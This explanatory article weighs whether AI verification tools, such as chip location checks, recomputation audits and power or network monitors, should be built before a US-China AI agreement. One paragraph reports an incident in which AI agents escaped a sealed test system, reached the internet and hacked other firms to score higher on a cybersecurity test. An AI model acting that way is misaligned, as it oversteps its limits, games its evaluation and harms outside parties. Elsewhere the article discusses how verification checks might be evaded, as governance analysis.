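# Should AI verification infrastructure be built before there is an international agreement?

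## What does it mean to build AI verification before an agreement?

AI verification means checking whether a party's claims about its AI development or use are true, without having to trust that party. The party may be a state, such as China or the United States, or a company that trains AI models. Verification infrastructure is the devices, chip features, software, facilities, standards and trained staff that these checks need. The closest parallel is arms control, where a limit on missiles is of little use to either side unless each can find out whether the other is keeping to it.

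There is no such limit on AI yet, and no international agreement that needs checks of this kind. But research groups, companies and legislators have started to build some of the tools or to require them, and people disagree about whether they should wait. Much of the answer depends on what "building" means, which can range from a computer scientist's prototype to a legally required location check on exported chips.

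### Why the checks centre on chips

Inspectors cannot yet examine an AI model directly and determine its capabilities reliably enough to convince an outside party, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists. Verification therefore focuses on what goes into a model: data, algorithms and computing power. Data and algorithms are files, which anyone who has them can copy. Computing power comes from AI chips, processors that companies such as Nvidia design for training and running AI models. Data centres house thousands of these chips.

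The Board gives five reasons for checking the chips. Advanced AI requires them, and the computing power used to train the leading models has doubled roughly every six months for a decade. Large clusters of chips are hard to hide. A government can withhold chips from a buyer, but it cannot withhold an algorithm that is already public. Inspectors can count chips and measure their speed, memory and connections. Few companies are involved in making the chips, and one manufacturer, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced AI chips.

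Some of these reasons are stronger than others. China is trying to build its own chip industry. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that Chinese buyers had placed few orders for the Nvidia chips they were allowed to buy, as AsiaOne reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He thought China's effort was "probably many years behind". If it succeeds, though, a feature built into American-designed chips will cover a shrinking share of the chips China runs.

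The size of a data centre may also become a poorer guide to whether it needs inspecting. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume the worst case, in which developers can spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss of efficiency, and better algorithms may quickly increase what a given number of chips can do. Inspectors would then have to cover small sites as well as large ones. They still conclude that a few years of intense work could make rules about data-centre computation checkable at scale.

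Satellites and intelligence services can help detect new power lines and buildings, but they cannot reliably show what the chips inside are computing. Checking that requires the owner's cooperation. Three claims that an owner might make illustrate what this cooperation would involve.

The first claim to verify is that a cluster only runs models and does not train them. This would matter if an agreement halted the training of new models but let existing services continue. Chips that train a large model together exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, whereas chips that answer users' questions usually work in smaller groups. An inspector could therefore look for signs of training by fitting power meters and network monitors around the machines. The Board describes tamper-detecting versions that would report each chip's energy use and communication patterns, but notes that they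 cannot show what the chips are computing, so the evidence is circumstantial. Reinforcement learning makes that evidence harder to interpret, because a model trained this way spends much of its time producing attempts at a task, which can look much like serving customers from the outside.

A developer might also claim that the model now serving the public is the one that passed the safety tests. The parties could check this with a cryptographic commitment, a short string that a computer derives from a file. Any change to the file changes the string, and nobody can work back from the string to the file. The testers record the string for the model they tested, and the machines serving the public later produce a signed string for the model they have loaded. If the two match, the models are the same. A match does not show that the tests were good. Every routine update also changes the string,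 so the parties would need a rule on how much a developer may change before testing again.

The hardest claim to verify is that training follows the declared code and data. The developer would save commitments to the code, the data and the model's intermediate states during training. Inspectors would later rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training to see whether they get the same result, a method known as recomputation. Checking only a sample reduces the computation required. If a developer has falsified a fraction *f* of the stretches and the inspectors rerun *n* of them, the chance of rerunning at least one falsified stretch is 1 − (1 − *f*)<sup>*n*</sup>. With 300 reruns, that chance is about 95% if one stretch in a hundred is falsified, but about 26% if one in a thousand is.

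That arithmetic holds only if a rerun always exposes a false stretch. But the same code can give very slightly different numbers each time it runs, so inspectors must allow some tolerance, which a careful cheat could try to exploit. A larger gap is that rerunning declared work cannot reveal a second, undeclared training run in another building. To rule that out, inspectors need a credible count of the chips and some idea of where they all are.

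Verification need not rely on chips alone. The Board also lists audits by people, software logs that are hard to falsify, and legal protection for employees who report false claims. It describes a reporting scheme that would need no new hardware. A developer would notify its government or an international body before a very large training run, and the company renting out the computing power would confirm the notice before granting access.

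### Verification, enforcement and export-control monitoring

Verification detects breaches of a rule, while enforcement prevents or punishes them. In export-control monitoring, a state tracks its own exports to see whether they have gone to a buyer or country that its national rules forbid. People often confuse the three because the same equipment can serve all of them. On the road, for example, a speed camera detects a breach, a limiter in the engine prevents one, and a hire company's tracker shows the company whether its car has crossed a border.

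For AI chips, the counterpart of the engine limiter is remote disabling, which means stopping or slowing a chip remotely, either by sending a command or by withholding a licence the chip needs to keep running. The parties to an agreement could do without it and respond to violations with diplomacy, trade sanctions or withdrawal from the deal, as they often do in arms control. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board notes that some verification technologies could also prevent violations, and that governments' ability to withhold chips would allow them to tie verification to enforcement. It adds that this ability also makes chips a contested basis for verification, since some countries already restrict their export.

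Export-control monitoring differs from verification in who has consented and who learns what. Under an agreement, each side would both submit to checks and carry them out. Harack and colleagues call these roles Prover and Verifier, and expect some agreements to require states to play both. When the United States tracks Nvidia chips abroad, it learns something about foreign buyers, but China learns nothing about American data centres. This tracking doesn't require a treaty, and the buyer may have had little choice about accepting it.

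An export official wants to know where a chip is and who has it, while a treaty inspector mostly wants to know what it is doing. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese customers can rent computing power, according to AsiaOne. A location check would not detect such rentals, because the chip is where the exporter said it would be and only the customer is elsewhere. The Board itself lists renting capacity abroad as one of the workarounds.

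People debating whether to build early often conflate these activities. For example, a good argument for including network monitors in a treaty does not justify remote disabling, and an objection to remote disabling does not apply to a power meter that can only measure.

### A ladder of building early

People use "building early" to describe four stages of work: laboratory research, test racks and pilot data centres, dormant features in chips on sale, and features switched on because a law or contract requires them. How much a government or company can undo differs between stages, and it does not steadily decrease from the first to the last.

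Laboratory research includes designs, prototypes and small demonstrations. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) describes a demonstration by OpenMined, a nonprofit, with the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies AI risks, and the AI company Anthropic. The participants could inspect the checking code before running it on private data from more than one organisation, and no organisation's data was exposed to the others. Both sides can need this secrecy. The developer wants to protect its model, while the tester may have questions about biological weapons that are dangerous in themselves, or that a developer could train its model to pass if it saw them beforehand. A funder can end such research and lose only the money already spent, since the research doesn't change anyone's chips. Published findings stay public, however, including any about how to defeat the checks.

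Test racks and pilot data centres let people try the tools on working equipment. A pilot might fit one rack of servers with power meters and network recorders. A more ambitious one would try out the neutral data centre that Harack proposes, a very secure site overseen by both sides. A Prover could bring records of earlier computations there and have agreed code check the records without revealing them.

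Pilots matter because experts disagree widely about whether the hardware will work. The estimates that the Board collected for chip-based verification between states range from reaching production at scale in two years for tens of millions of dollars to total impossibility. If a pilot uses an off-chip mechanism, a device added around existing chips, an owner who dislikes the result can unplug it and return the machines to their previous state. But the owner cannot take back information the pilot has already revealed, such as readings that an outsider has copied or a layout that a visiting engineer remembers.

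Dormant features are circuits or functions that manufacturers include in the chips they sell but don't use for verification. Some of these features already exist. Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips support confidential computing, which shields data during processing and lets the data's owner confirm what code is handling it. The industry developed it for commercial customers rather than for treaties. Harack thinks it is probably good enough to begin verifying claims about commercial models, but would not rely on it to withstand a determined attempt by the United States or China to break it.

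Nobody can remove a circuit from a chip after the chip leaves the factory. The maker can drop the feature from its next generation, but chips already sold keep it for as long as they run. The feature stays dormant only if those who can issue the chip's software updates choose not to activate it, and the chip's owner may have no good way to confirm that it is dormant.

The position is nearly the reverse for features that are switched on and required. A software update could turn off a location check in a day, but the obligation behind it is harder to remove. A legislature has to repeal the law, or the parties have to renegotiate the contract. By then, companies have organised their sales around the requirement, officials have come to rely on the data, and foreign buyers have formed their own views of the supplier. The Chip Security Act, American legislation on confirming the location of exported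 AI chips, aims to require this kind of feature for export control.

Verification tools do not have to go through these stages in order, or at all. Location checks can be close to a legal requirement while recomputing training runs is still a research problem, and putting removable meters on a rack commits its owner to much less than putting a circuit in every chip. Whether it is wise to build early may therefore depend on both the stage and the tool.

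### Where the US-China talks stand

An agreement on advanced AI would mean little without the United States and China, so their talks are the best indication of how early efforts to reach one are. According to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), officials from the two countries first met on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, after a summit between Presidents Biden and Xi the previous November. Later in 2024, in Lima, the two presidents affirmed that humans must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the US administration changed. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* attributes the lapse mainly to staffing, because diplomats and security officials ran the channel without institutions that had both technical knowledge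 of advanced models and authority over them.

Official talks stopped for more than two years. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University called this gap remarkable given the pace of the technology. The talks resumed because of the May 2026 summit in Beijing, where Presidents Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold a dialogue on AI, as Zhu reported in *Sino-US cooperation on AI on the table* (2026). Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of the summit, but Asia Society observed in the following months that Washington had issued no parallel statement.

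Expectations for the first meeting were low. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, thought the two sides might try to settle basic terms such as what counts as a frontier AI model, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*. Bessent and Chinese Vice Premier He Lifeng met in New York on 20 September, mainly to discuss trade and AI, The Korea Times reported in *Bessent says US, China had successful meeting with focus on trade, AI* (2026). Four days later, China's commerce ministry called the AI discussion the first dialogue on the subject under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

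Trump and Xi then met in Washington, and on 25 September the White House announced a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", using the Trump administration's name for AI, with its next meeting due by November. The two sides would also set up a channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents. Berkowitz noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to disclose. Bessent said on 10 November that the two governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. In September, however, Trump had expressed reluctance to add guardrails that might make the United States lose its lead, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

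The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, and that AI should not launch major military operations by itself. The public account of this understanding relies on Bessent's description. On 28 November, Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) pointed out that neither side had explained how it would work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) gives a broader version of the outcome but no checkable terms. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

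As of early December 2026, none of this is a verified limit on AI development. The two governments have not agreed to cap what anyone may train, and neither has a right to inspect the other's data centres. The Shenzhen understanding would also be a difficult place to begin inspections. Harack and colleagues rate the regulation of AI-enabled weapons as verifiable only to a very limited extent today, and to a limited extent after five years of serious effort, because the devices move and armed forces guard them closely. They rate rules for data-centre computation as unverifiable today but verifiable after the same five years of effort.

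Asia Society expects the dialogue to take at least one to two years. It expects the talks to begin with shared worries such as cyberattacks and the misuse of biology, and to produce technical exchanges and narrow confidence-building measures before anything like an arms-control treaty. It also thinks neither government yet has an institution with both the skill to evaluate advanced models and the authority to act on the findings. The Board thinks sophisticated on-chip checks would take a few years to develop and to reach enough of the world's computing power. Governments that wait for a treaty before starting work on verification could have to sign it without the means to check compliance, while those that start now may be building for a treaty that never comes.

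## What would be gained by building early?

Supporters of early work argue that governments may want to limit AI at short notice, that they will not accept limits they cannot check, and that the tools for checking take years to mature. A government that waits until it wants a treaty may have to choose between intrusive inspections, shutting down data centres and having no deal. Someone who opposes any limit on AI today can still accept this argument, because it concerns only what governments will be able to do later.

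### How quickly governments might want limits

Shocks have pushed rivals into agreements before. The United States and the Soviet Union signed a partial ban on nuclear tests in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban Missile Crisis. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND, point to the diplomacy that followed that crisis and the 9/11 attacks. They think a terrorist attack using AI, a near miss or an alarming experiment could have a similar effect.

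In 2026 the AI industry had something like a near miss. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had broken out of a sealed test system, got onto the internet and hacked at least two other firms to score higher on a cybersecurity test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, and that the world might have to pace AI development so society could adapt.

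A week later, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that senior executives were among the signatories. The signatories asked the US government to back international work on technical and political ways to control the speed of automated AI development, in which AI systems do the research that produces the next AI systems. They did not ask anyone to slow down now. They argued that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no way to slow down together.

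OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter, and its signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The blogger thezvi collected signatories' reasons in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, and many of them wanted to have the option of a slowdown. Dean Ball of OpenAI, for example, did not know whether or when one would be necessary, but thought it would be negligent to have no plan for it. By a count that thezvi reprinted, the signatories on the evening of publication made up only about 10% of Anthropic's employees and 4% of the combined staff of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The letter is good evidence that well-informed people fear a slowdown will be needed soon, but weaker evidence of what Washington or Beijing will do.

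Politicians did act in the following weeks. A letter posted by the New York State Assembly (2026) on 4 September called on AI companies to negotiate a joint framework for pacing their work that third parties could verify. On 21 September, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026) described the US-China warning channel as a proposal facing serious mistrust. The two governments agreed to it that week, along with faster work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree* (2026). On 29 September, President Trump, who had earlier been reluctant about guardrails, agreed on voluntary safety standards with the heads of the main AI companies, including independent audits, as reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

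None of these steps limits what anyone may train, but they show that official positions on AI can shift within weeks, much faster than anyone can design a chip.

### Whether governments need to be able to check

A limit on AI would put rival governments in a prisoner's dilemma. Both might prefer that both hold back, but each would gain by carrying on while the other held back, so neither wants to go first. Baker and colleagues expect that states may refuse to limit their own AI work unless they can trust others to do the same. In an August 2026 report, the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, drew a similar lesson from nuclear arms control: parties often need to be able to verify an agreement before they will enter it.

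Harack and colleagues cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which became possible partly because new ways of verifying missiles had given negotiators more options. The checks were still intrusive. For thirteen years, thirty American inspectors lived beside a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk and watched every truck that left the gate, while Soviet inspectors did the same at a plant in Utah, according to Uppsala University (2026).

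Governments sometimes sign agreements that they cannot check. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing verification regime. The Soviet Union signed it but ran a large secret weapons programme. In 1963 the two superpowers banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, which they could detect from a distance, but left out underground tests, which would have required inspections.

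So governments may accept a limit without verification if cheating would gain them little, or if they could see the cheating from outside. A cap on training the most capable AI models meets neither condition, because a country that cheated might gain a great deal and satellites cannot show what chips are computing. Verification matters most for this kind of limit, but it cannot make governments want restraint. Daley points out that if a large enough lead in AI brought a lasting advantage, the leading country would have little reason to accept even mutual monitoring.

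### How long the tools take

Some checks could start soon. Whistleblower programmes and interviews with staff need no new technology, but their value depends on how loyal the staff are or how well they lie. Harack and colleagues think engineers might design, build and deploy off-chip devices in as little as several months of focused effort. They expect new on-chip features to take several years, because manufacturers have to produce new chips, which then have to become a meaningful part of the world's supply.

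*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cites a more specific estimate for the on-chip route: 18 months to four years of development, then another four years for the chips to spread widely enough, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Work that started in January 2027 would finish between mid-2032 and early 2035. The paper also warns that the tools may arrive after the conditions that make them workable have gone. China's efforts to build its own chip industry are a reason to take that warning seriously.

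These numbers are a stronger reason to start early on some tools than on others. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. According to the Institute for Progress, a simple model from the research organisation METR has AI able to do over 99% of AI research and development tasks by 2032. If such forecasts are roughly right, a new chip feature begun today would arrive after the period when governments were most likely to want it. It would help only if AI progressed more slowly than forecast, or if an agreement lasted long enough for better chips to replace cruder checks. Judging by lead times, off-chip devices and trained inspectors are better suited to a crisis in the next two or three years.

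The estimate of several months also covers only making and installing the devices. A rival state would still want to know that the devices could withstand determined attempts to cheat. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could probably get around both on-chip and off-chip checks until research makes substantial progress. The Institute for Progress finds that most of the promising technologies do not yet exist as working prototypes and that, by some optimistic measures, barely 50 people worldwide work on technical AI verification. That figure is rough, but even a field several times larger would be small for developing equipment that may have to resist a great power's intelligence services.

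### What waiting would leave

The Institute for Progress thinks that governments wanting a reliable agreement on AI risks today would probably have to resort to measures such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. An inspector who cannot tell training from serving customers can only be sure that nobody is training a forbidden model if the machines are off. A plan to slow one dangerous kind of research could therefore stop nearly everything the data centres do. With better tools, governments could limit that research while the same data centres kept serving hospitals and businesses.

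The institute also worries that, after a serious incident, governments under public pressure might rush through blunt domestic laws. A ban on new data centres, for example, would slow AI research but also stop people using AI to solve other problems.

This argument sometimes makes the alternatives sound worse than they are. A government that waited could still use the notification scheme that the UN Scientific Advisory Board described and protect employees who report violations. Baker and colleagues think that checks based on staff could give some assurance with relatively little preparation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* finds existing tools sufficient for reporting and licensing inside one country, where courts can punish a company that lies. But nobody could quickly assemble evidence about other people's computations that would convince a rival state.

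### The Institute for Progress plan

The institute proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led jointly by industry and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government's main body for testing advanced AI. No organisation is currently responsible for having verification tools ready if governments need them soon. The consortium would decide which claims are worth verifying, set deadlines and pay technical teams.

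Building early would also give researchers equipment to experiment on. A single advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, and a full rack over $3 million, so most university groups cannot afford to risk breaking one by attaching experimental devices. An ideal cluster for building prototypes might cost tens of millions. The institute wants AI companies and cloud providers to donate hardware for shared testbeds, where researchers could tamper with the checks and try to defeat them.

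Some of the money would go into prizes. One possible contest would ask teams to work out from telemetry, such as power draw and temperature, whether a data centre is training a model or running one. Early evidence suggests this may be easy when nobody is disguising the workload, so the institute would reward methods that still work when someone is. Another would aim to speed up zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove that a computation was correct without revealing anything else about it. These proofs are currently far too slow for large AI models. Prizes may help, since an earlier industry competition, ZPrize, paid out over $4 million for faster zero-knowledge cryptography and produced average speed-ups of 2.3 to 11.3 times, depending on the category.

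A larger competition would give each team its own small cluster and have the teams make mock agreements, for example to run models but not train them. Teams would win money by cheating without being caught, or by proving that another team had cheated. The institute accepts that such a contest could not match an attack by a top intelligence service. A contest is also unlikely to reveal that someone could defeat a system by blackmailing an employee or by hiding a flaw in the hardware before delivery. The institute recommends separate testing by intelligence agencies, as well as a pilot data centre to find out whether all the parts work together at an acceptable cost.

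Nearly all of this is research and piloting, which does not change the chips on sale. But the same report supports the Chip Security Act and tighter export controls on China, so not all of the institute's programme is neutral preparation for a treaty.

### Pilots already running

Two small companies have begun work of this kind, according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a recomputation pilot on one rack of Nvidia H200 chips. Network taps copy the data passing between the machines so that the system can rerun some of their computations. Amodo is also working on ways to fingerprint network data, analyse power use and prove that a machine has wiped its memory, which could otherwise hold an undeclared model.

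Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted instruments to racks of Nvidia H100 servers inside a research cluster. A government-funded red team, whose job is to try to break the system, controls the test plan and publishes the results, including the failures. This should make the findings more convincing than a demonstration by Lucid alone, because Lucid has an interest in showing that verification works.

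The pilots are very small compared with what a treaty would have to cover. A rack of H200s contains a few dozen chips, whereas the largest models already needed tens of thousands in 2025, according to Harack and colleagues. A successful test on one rack would show that a method can work, but it would be little help in estimating the cost of installing it across a country's data centres or the number of false alarms it would produce there.

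### A rule for deciding

Option value is the worth of being able to do something later, even if no one ever does it, as with a fire escape in a building that never burns. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, applies this idea to AI by proposing an "off switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to halt AI development on demand. The paper favors a halt, but argues that even people who don't want one should want humanity to be able to stop if it decides to.

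Fire escapes are cheap, though, and they do not make a fire more likely. Verification tools cost money, can do harm and may change whether governments want to negotiate at all. A simple rule takes account of these effects. Build early if

*p*<sub>1</sub> × *q*<sub>1</sub> × *V* − *p*<sub>0</sub> × *q*<sub>0</sub> × *V* > *C* + *H*

Here *p* is the chance that governments seek an agreement that needs verification, *q* is the chance that the agreement then works, and *V* is the value of a working agreement. *C* is the cost of building early, and *H* is the direct harm, such as leaked secrets or new ways to coerce other countries. The subscripts 1 and 0 mark values with and without early building.

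Suppose, for illustration, that governments have a 20% chance of seeking an agreement whether or not anyone builds early, and that early building raises the agreement's chance of working from 20% to 50%. The gain is then 0.20 × 0.5 × *V* − 0.20 × 0.2 × *V*, or 0.06*V*. But if early building also makes the other side suspicious and reduces the chance of an agreement being sought to 8%, the first term falls to 0.04*V*, the same as the second, and the gain is zero even before subtracting any costs or harms.

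The table below adds some other illustrative cases.

| Illustrative case | *p*<sub>0</sub> | *p*<sub>1</sub> | *q*<sub>0</sub> | *q*<sub>1</sub> | Gain before costs and harms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early building does not affect interest in a deal | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.06*V* |
| Early building causes strong distrust | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Ready tools make a deal more attractive | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.085*V* |
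| Improvised checks would work nearly as well | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.02*V* |
| Tools help little and cause mild distrust | 0.20 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0 |

If *V* is positive, building early produces a gain only when *p*<sub>1</sub>/*p*<sub>0</sub> is greater than *q*<sub>0</sub>/*q*<sub>1</sub>. Before costs, a tool that raises the chance of success from 20% to 50% is worth having if it reduces the chance of negotiations by less than 60%. If the tool raises the chance of success only to 25%, the reduction must be less than 20%. Weak tools that annoy the other side are therefore the worst candidates for early building.

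The financial cost is unlikely to settle the question. If an early research programme cost $100 million, a gain of 0.06*V* would cover it if a working agreement was worth at least about $1.7 billion, which is not much for preventing an international disaster. The answer depends far more on *p*<sub>1</sub> and *H*, which nobody has measured. Both also vary with what people build. A published paper on power meters probably changes *p*<sub>1</sub> very little, while a compulsory tracking feature in exported chips might change it a lot.

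### Political will and the test-ban dispute

Some critics think politics is the obstacle to an AI agreement, so better technology would not bring one closer. Their best historical example is the failure to ban all nuclear tests in 1963. The instruments of the time could not always distinguish an underground test from an earthquake, so inspectors would sometimes have had to visit the site. The Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year, and the United States was asking for seven.

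Both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt a government should accept and how much spying it would risk by letting inspectors in. Daley stresses that neither came from a seismologist. The two sides also disagreed about inspection procedures and treaty language, and the negotiations failed to produce a full ban.

Real technical problems gave opponents of a test ban more arguments. A country could muffle a nuclear explosion by setting it off in a large underground cavity, but estimates of how practical this was relied on uncertain assumptions about geology and construction, so each side could choose the assumptions that supported its case. Daley expects similar disputes about AI. Governments would have to decide how large a secret training run inspectors must be able to catch, how reliably and how quickly. Measurement alone can't settle these questions, because the answers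 depend on how much risk governments should accept.

He even thinks better monitoring could make agreement harder. As analysis improves, an inspector can infer more secrets from the same data, so the inspected country shares less. The inspector then has more doubts and a reason to demand more access.

Part of this objection has a good answer. The argument over three or seven inspections arose because the instruments left room for doubt, and work on instruments can reduce that doubt. In the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured nuclear explosions at each other's test sites. Two years later the governments agreed on new checks for a 1974 treaty that limited the size of underground tests, and the treaty finally came into force. This technical work helped, but both governments already wanted the agreement.

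The full test ban is a less encouraging example. Daley notes that an international Group of Scientific Experts spent two decades developing and testing ideas that negotiators later built into the treaty's verification system. The treaty opened for signature in 1996 but has still not come into force. Harack and colleagues are optimistic about the technology, but they also say that political will is required.

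So the political objection reduces the value of building early but doesn't eliminate it. If the chance of governments seeking an agreement is 2% rather than 20%, the gain in the example falls from 0.06*V* to 0.006*V*. The objection also affects what people should build. Daley recommends running joint tests in short cycles, before negotiating positions harden, to measure both how much cheating each system catches and how much secret information it leaks. A group with both American and Chinese members has begun to discuss how the two countries could do research that both would trust. Its paper, *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), finds that the available methods vary in maturity and need more research and testing.

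### Waiting for better AI, or spending the money elsewhere

AI systems may soon do much of this research faster and more cheaply than people can. The Institute for Progress describes an experiment on an open AI safety problem in which Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar amount of time improved it by 23%. If that ability carries over to verification, a dollar spent in 2028 could buy far more research than a dollar spent now.

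Much of the delay, however, has little to do with research. Getting the chips into use takes four of the five and a half to eight years in the on-chip estimate. People also have to install devices in working data centres, let hostile experts attack them and persuade a rival government to accept the results. And AI that can do this research unaided might be what prompts governments to seek limits, so it could arrive just when verification is needed. It may make sense to leave some of the software and mathematics until AI can do them cheaply, and to start now on testbeds, installation trials and shared standards.

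Another objection is that the money and the people could do more good elsewhere. Only six of the Institute for Progress's own 23 recommendations are about developing verification. One of the others is to spend $80 million a year on detecting new diseases early, which would be useful even if no country ever signed an AI treaty. Verification also needs hardware security experts, who could otherwise protect AI companies from theft.

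Supporters reply that verification has other uses. Customers may be readier to buy AI products if an outsider can confirm that the seller protects or deletes their data, as Lawfare has argued. AI companies could prove to one another that they had left dangerous virology data out of their training. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) adds that checks on exported chips would strengthen US enforcement immediately and test methods that a later agreement could use. In the decision rule, benefits like these offset the cost *C*. But the export-control benefit goes only to the United States, and it comes from the kind of early building most likely to make China suspicious.

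Because so few people work in the field, the first additional teams should make a large difference, which is a reason to spend tens of millions of dollars. A programme ten times larger would not necessarily be ten times as useful, especially while there are so few trained people to hire.

### False confidence and bad agreements

A government might trust a verification system because it exists and has passed some tests, and then sign an agreement that does not protect the country. Even a system that works perfectly can be checking compliance with the wrong rule. Baker and colleagues give the example of a limit on the number of operations used to train a model. Inspectors might confirm beyond doubt that a model was trained within the limit, and the model might still be dangerous. Daley adds that developers can now give a model new abilities without another training run, by letting it compute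 for longer when it answers, so a limit on training may become a poor guide to what AI can do. According to thezvi, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute criticised "Pacing the Frontier" by asking what oversight would solve if machines began to improve themselves.

The decision rule understates this danger because it values a failed agreement at zero. A country that kept its promises while its rival secretly broke them could end up worse off than with no agreement. If that loss were as large as the benefit of a working agreement, an agreement with a 50% chance of working would be worth nothing on average.

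Early testing is also the best way to discover that a system deserves little confidence. Lucid's red team can publish a failure now, when the main harm is some embarrassment for a startup. If the same weakness were discovered after a treaty, one side might already have exploited it. Governments that improvise checks during a crisis would know even less about how well those checks worked. The risk of false confidence is therefore a strong reason to publish negative results, but it does little to justify delaying the tests.

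The most fundamental objection is that *V* may be negative. Better tools could make a harmful agreement or heavy regulation more likely, and if so, every improvement in *q* makes the outcome worse. Even supporters of strict limits accept that the drawbacks would be large. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) acknowledges that its proposal would give up useful AI capabilities, create some risk of authoritarian control, surrender America's technological lead, impose costs on industry and possibly leak sensitive information. It still favours the agreement on the grounds that racing to build superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, is more dangerous.

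People who defend option value reply that governments can leave the tools unused, but this is only partly reassuring. The people who decide to use them may not be the people burdened by them, and officials may be more tempted to regulate something once they can monitor it cheaply. Baker and colleagues suggest safeguards such as limiting checks to large-scale computing and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

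Whether *V* is positive or negative depends on which agreement would follow and what would happen otherwise. Someone who thinks governments will leave AI alone unless verification makes control easy has good reason to oppose early building. The Institute for Progress expects a serious incident would lead governments to restrict AI anyway, and that without better tools they would restrict far more of it than necessary.

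## How do location checks and remote disabling work, and what powers do they give?

The harm from building verification tools early depends on what each tool lets its operator learn or control. Critics worry most about remote disabling and about location checks, which time a chip's reply to a message to calculate the farthest away the chip could be.

### Timing a signal

No signal travels faster than light, so a computer that answers quickly must be nearby. *Location Verification for AI Chips* (2024), from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, proposes checking exported chips this way. The checks rely on landmarks, which are servers whose positions the checker already knows. Each check has four steps:

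1. A landmark sends the chip a challenge, a random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The chip signs the number with its secret key. Only the holder of the key can produce the signature, but anyone with a matching public key can check it. The manufacturer stores the secret key in a part of the chip that should never release it.
3. The chip returns the signed number. The landmark checks the signature and notes how long the reply took.
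4. The landmark converts that time into the greatest distance the chip could be from it.

In optical fibre, light covers about 200 km per millisecond. The signal has to go out and come back, so each millisecond of the round trip allows at most 100 km:

greatest distance (km) = 100 × round-trip time (ms)

Suppose a landmark in Singapore receives a valid reply after 4 ms. The chip is then within 400 km. It cannot be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 km away, because a signal would need at least 26 ms to get there and back. A smuggler could leave a decoy computer in Singapore to answer for the chip, but without the key, the decoy would have to forward the challenge to Shenzhen and wait for the answer, which would also take at least 26 ms.

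A slow reply is much weaker evidence, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. IAPS found that the average round trip between Seoul and Shanghai took about 356 ms, slightly longer than between Seoul and Bratislava, which are about nine times as far apart. By the formula, a 356 ms reply shows only that the chip is within 35,600 km, which is more than the distance between any two places on Earth. The check can therefore show that a chip is outside a forbidden country, but it cannot prove that the chip is inside one.

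IAPS illustrates location checks with real network timings and a landmark server in Osaka. A chip in central Tokyo would reply in about 9.3 ms, which means it must be within 933 km of Osaka and can't be in China. If the buyer resold the chip to a company in Shanghai, the reply would take about 48.5 ms, which would show only that the chip was within 4,848 km. That range includes both Japan and much of China, so officials would have a reason to investigate but no proof of smuggling.

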